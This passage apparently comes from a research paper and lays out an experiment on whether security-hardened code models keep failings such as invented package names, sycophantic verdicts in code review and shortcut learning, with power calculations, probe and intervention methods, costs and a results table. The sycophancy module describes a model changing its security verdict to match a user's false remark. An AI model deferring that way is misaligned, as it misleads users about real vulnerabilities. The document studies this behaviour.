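Two further checks would show whether the experiment works. The first is the null test in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which compares two samples from the same model and should find no difference. The second is to run the experiment on a model with a known fault, such as one trained to invent package names. If the experiment misses that fault, finding no difference elsewhere would be weak evidence that none exists.

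### A module for each failing

To test for hallucination, the study can reuse the prompts that Spracklen and colleagues gave to plain CodeLlama-7B. A script would look up every package name in a saved, dated copy of PyPI and npm, because someone may later register an invented name on the live registries, as Churilov found. The copy should also record when each package first appeared, so that the study can separately count packages newer than the model's training data. The model may have guessed those names before the packages existed. To catch invented functions such as `subprocess.escape`, the script can install pinned versions of the real packages and check that each function exists.

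For sycophancy, every false remark needs a true partner. The model reviews the flawed and the repaired username handler, each with no remark and with two opposite ones:

| | User says it is safe | User says it is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed handler | False assurance | True warning |
| Repaired handler | True assurance | False warning |

A deferential model will change its verdict on both handlers to match the remark. The repaired handler also helps detect a model that flags all code as a result of hardening. Such a model would flag the vulnerable handler despite the false assurance, but it would flag the repaired one too.

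Users' advice can be paired in the same way. One user asks for `shell=True` because "usernames are short, so it's safe", and another asks for an argument list because "a shell would be unsafe here". The two remarks should match in length and tone. The study should record whether the code is secure and whether the model corrects the mistaken user. The original SVEN models can't be used for the review because they only complete code.

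For shortcut learning, the developers would train extra hardened models, each without one family of weaknesses, and test them on that family. They should leave out whole families because CWE numbers overlap, as they did in SVEN's test. The study should also vary a program's appearance independently of its security:

| | Secure | Insecure |
|---|---|---|
| Looks secure | Calls `shlex.quote` and uses the result | Calls `shlex.quote` and discards the result |
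| Looks insecure | Uses a shell, but only for two listed names | Uses a shell for any name |

The model doesn't have to write these programs. Researchers can feed it each one and record $\ell$, the average log-probability it gives to the tokens. With the first sign showing whether the program is secure and the second whether it looks secure, the effects of security and appearance are

$$E_{\text{security}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\ell_{++} + \ell_{+-} - \ell_{-+} - \ell_{--})$$

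$$E_{\text{appearance}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\ell_{++} - \ell_{+-} + \ell_{-+} - \ell_{--})$$

If hardening raises the first number, the model has learned something about security itself, but if it raises only the second, the model has learned a shortcut. The four programs differ in length and style, but comparing the hardened model's scores with the base model's scores on the same texts cancels out most of the effect. A model may still give a higher score to a program it would never write, so the study should check these scores against generated code.

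### How many tasks are enough?

Suppose that a failing occurs in 10% of one model's outputs and 15% of another's. With a two-sided 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of independent outputs needed from each model is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.15 \times 0.85)}{0.05^2} \approx 680$$

A difference in differences combines four estimated rates instead of two, so detecting a five-point difference takes about twice as many outputs per cell. Each of the four cells needs about 1,370 outputs, or 5,500 in total.

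Repeated outputs for one task are not independent. Tessa and colleagues requested ten programs for each of 67 prompts, 670 in all. If two outputs for the same task have a correlation of $\rho$, then $m$ outputs for each of $T$ tasks are worth

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{Tm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. The audit doesn't report $\rho$. A rough stand-in is 0.57, the share of the variance in insecurity that the task explained in the tests by Rahman and colleagues. The 670 outputs are then worth about 109. Even 100 programs per prompt would raise this only to 117, because the limit is the number of tasks. The true figure may be lower still, since the 57% comes from many models pooled together and one model's programs probably resemble each other more.

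SVEN's 5.8% on the unit tests is based on 109 effective outputs, so its margin of error is about plus or minus 4.4 points. Tessa and colleagues gave no margin of error for SVEN and SafeCoder because, they said, repeated runs produce identical output. But they had fixed the random seed, so each rerun repeated the same draw. A different seed or a different set of 67 tasks could give a different rate.

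Evaluations of language models often treat related outputs as independent, which makes their standard errors too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding that typical reported standard errors are 40% to 60% too small. Treating the audit's 670 outputs as independent would make its standard errors about 60% too small. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found a reading test on which the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by assuming independence.

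Testing both models on the same tasks recovers much of the lost power. A hard task tends to be hard for both versions, so its difficulty largely cancels when researchers subtract one failure rate from the other, task by task. Miller's formula for the number of tasks is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\left(\omega^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_h^2}{K}\right)}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference to detect, $K$ is the number of programs each model writes per task, and $\omega^2$ measures how much the true difference varies from task to task. The two $\sigma^2$ terms measure how much each model's outputs vary within a task. The table again uses rates of 10% and 15% and a $\rho$ of 0.57. The correlations between the models' failure rates on each task are assumptions, though two versions of one model should be quite similar.

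| Design | Programs per task | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Different tasks for each model | 10 | 419 per model |
| Same tasks, correlation 0.5 | 10 | 227 |
| Same tasks, correlation 0.8 | 10 | 112 |
| Same tasks, correlation 0.8 | 1 | 376 |

Writing ten programs per task instead of one therefore cuts the number of tasks needed by about 70% in the paired design with a correlation of 0.8, and by about 40% when the models are given different tasks.

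With a correlation of 0.8 between all four cells, detecting a difference in differences of five points takes about 215 tasks. Testing three failings increases the chance of a false positive, and a standard correction for this raises the number of tasks to about 286. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, includes this kind of correction and can simulate power when two models tend to fail the same tasks.

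To claim that a failing survived in full, researchers need to show that any change is smaller than a margin chosen in advance. A non-significant difference is not enough, because a small study can easily produce one. Munir and colleagues used a margin of ten points for models that wrote vulnerable code about 85% of the time. If a failing starts at 10%, a fall to 1% would count as no change under that margin. A margin of three points is more sensible, and testing it would take about 270 tasks under the same assumptions.

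### What could internal evidence add?

Two models can fail equally often for different reasons, and evidence from inside the models might distinguish those reasons. One way to get such evidence is with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read some property from a model's activations. Sternfeld and colleagues trained probes to predict, before the model had written any code, whether it would produce a secure and working program. Given one prompt that led to such a program and one that didn't, guessing would rank the first higher 50% of the time. The probes did so about 75% of the time when security depended on handling input properly, and 67% when it depended on a single choice, such as using a strong algorithm.

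Sternfeld and colleagues suggest probing a model before and after further training to see which vulnerabilities come from pretraining. The same method could be used to test hardening. If a probe trained on the base model still predicts the hardened model's failures, some of the internal signal remains after hardening.

But a probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. Yan and Yao trained probes that told safe code from vulnerable code with 71% to 87% accuracy. They also switched off individual attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, and measured how much the model's preference for safe code changed. A head's probe accuracy barely predicted its influence on that preference. For cross-site scripting, adjusting the most influential heads cut the share of flagged programs from 54.9% to 17.6%, while adjusting the heads with the best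 probes cut it only to 52.9%. They chose the settings on the test tasks, so these figures are a best case for the method.

Interventions are better evidence than probes. Researchers could find the attention heads that cause the base model to invent package names, then make the same change to those heads in the base, hardened and control models. If the change reduces invented names in all three, the models probably share a mechanism. If it works only in the base model, the hardened model may be failing for a new reason, even if it invents names at the same rate as the base model. Researchers should also change randomly chosen heads for comparison. Switching off one head at a time can miss heads that work together, so a negative result would be weak evidence.

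Internal measurements can also help decide what to test. Wendlinger and colleagues compared a model's internal direction for code security with its direction for hallucination in ordinary text. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was −0.31 in CodeLlama and −0.13 in Llama 3. Because both values are negative, pushing a model towards secure code might slightly reduce hallucination, though nobody has shown that this would apply to hallucinated package names. *Many Repairs, One Direction* describes transfer between types of vulnerability as unclear, so these tests should also include the held-out weaknesses.

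### Cost and access

With 300 tasks or prompts in each part and ten outputs per condition, three models would write 54,000 programs: 27,000 for the three wordings, 18,000 for the true and mistaken advice, and 9,000 for the package module. Rahman and colleagues tested more programs, 63,684, and ran each open model on a single consumer graphics card, though they compressed those with more than eight billion parameters. Compression can change a model's behaviour, so an experiment that uses it should compress all three models equally.

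The experiment would need 15 training runs, five each for the hardened, control and held-out versions. Together they would cost under $1,500 at the price reported for *SecPI*'s 32-billion-parameter model. Having a frontier model read every program would cost about $400, at the $7.30 per thousand that Rahman and colleagues paid. Most of the expense would be people's time. Many of Rahman and colleagues' 899 tasks could be reused, but someone would have to remove those with unstated requirements and write the matched programs for the shortcut module.

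The study should include CodeLlama-7B, to allow comparison with earlier results, and a much larger current open model. The models must be open because probes, and interventions such as SVEN, SafeCoder and constrained decoding, need access that companies don't provide to their closed models.

Outsiders can still compare a security reminder with a readability reminder on closed models, and run the package and review modules through the ordinary interface. They should use one dated version of the model and interleave the conditions, in case the company changes something during the study. Where a company sells fine-tuning, they can also train on secure and ordinary code, as Costa and Vicente did with secure and insecure code on GPT-4.1. But customers generally can't apply SafeCoder's masks and penalties, so this would test plain fine-tuning on secure code, not SafeCoder itself.

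### What each result would mean

In this table, $b$, $c$ and $h$ are the rates of a failing in the base, control and hardened models. Each failing needs its own verdict because hardening could remove one and leave another unchanged.

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| $h$ is within the margin of $b$, and mostly the same tasks fail | The hardened model inherited the failing in full |
| $h$ is well below both $b$ and $c$, but not near zero | It inherited the failing, and security training reduced it |
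| $h$ and $c$ are equally far below $b$ | Fine-tuning on any code reduces the failing, so security training deserves no special credit |
| $b$ is 10% or more, and $h$ shows no failures on 300 tasks | Inheritance is refuted for tasks like these; the failing probably affects at most about 1% of them |
| $h$ is close to $b$, but the failures overlap no more than chance predicts, while two runs of the base model overlap heavily | Inheritance is refuted in the strict sense, because new failures have replaced the old ones |
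| $h$ is well above both $b$ and $c$ | Security training made the failing worse, or created it if $b$ was near zero |
| $h$ and $c$ are equally far above $b$ | Fine-tuning in general did the damage |
| The perturbed wording, compared with the placebo, harms the base and hardened models equally | The hardened model inherited the sensitivity but kept its security gain in points |
| The perturbed wording harms only the hardened model | The sensitivity is new, and it reduces the security gain |
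| Compared with the control, hardening raises $E_{\text{appearance}}$ but not $E_{\text{security}}$ | Hardening taught a shortcut |
| Compared with the control, hardening raises $E_{\text{security}}$ even on held-out weaknesses, but not $E_{\text{appearance}}$ | The model learned something general about security, which counts against the shortcut explanation |
| The confidence interval includes both no change and a large change | The study was too small to decide |
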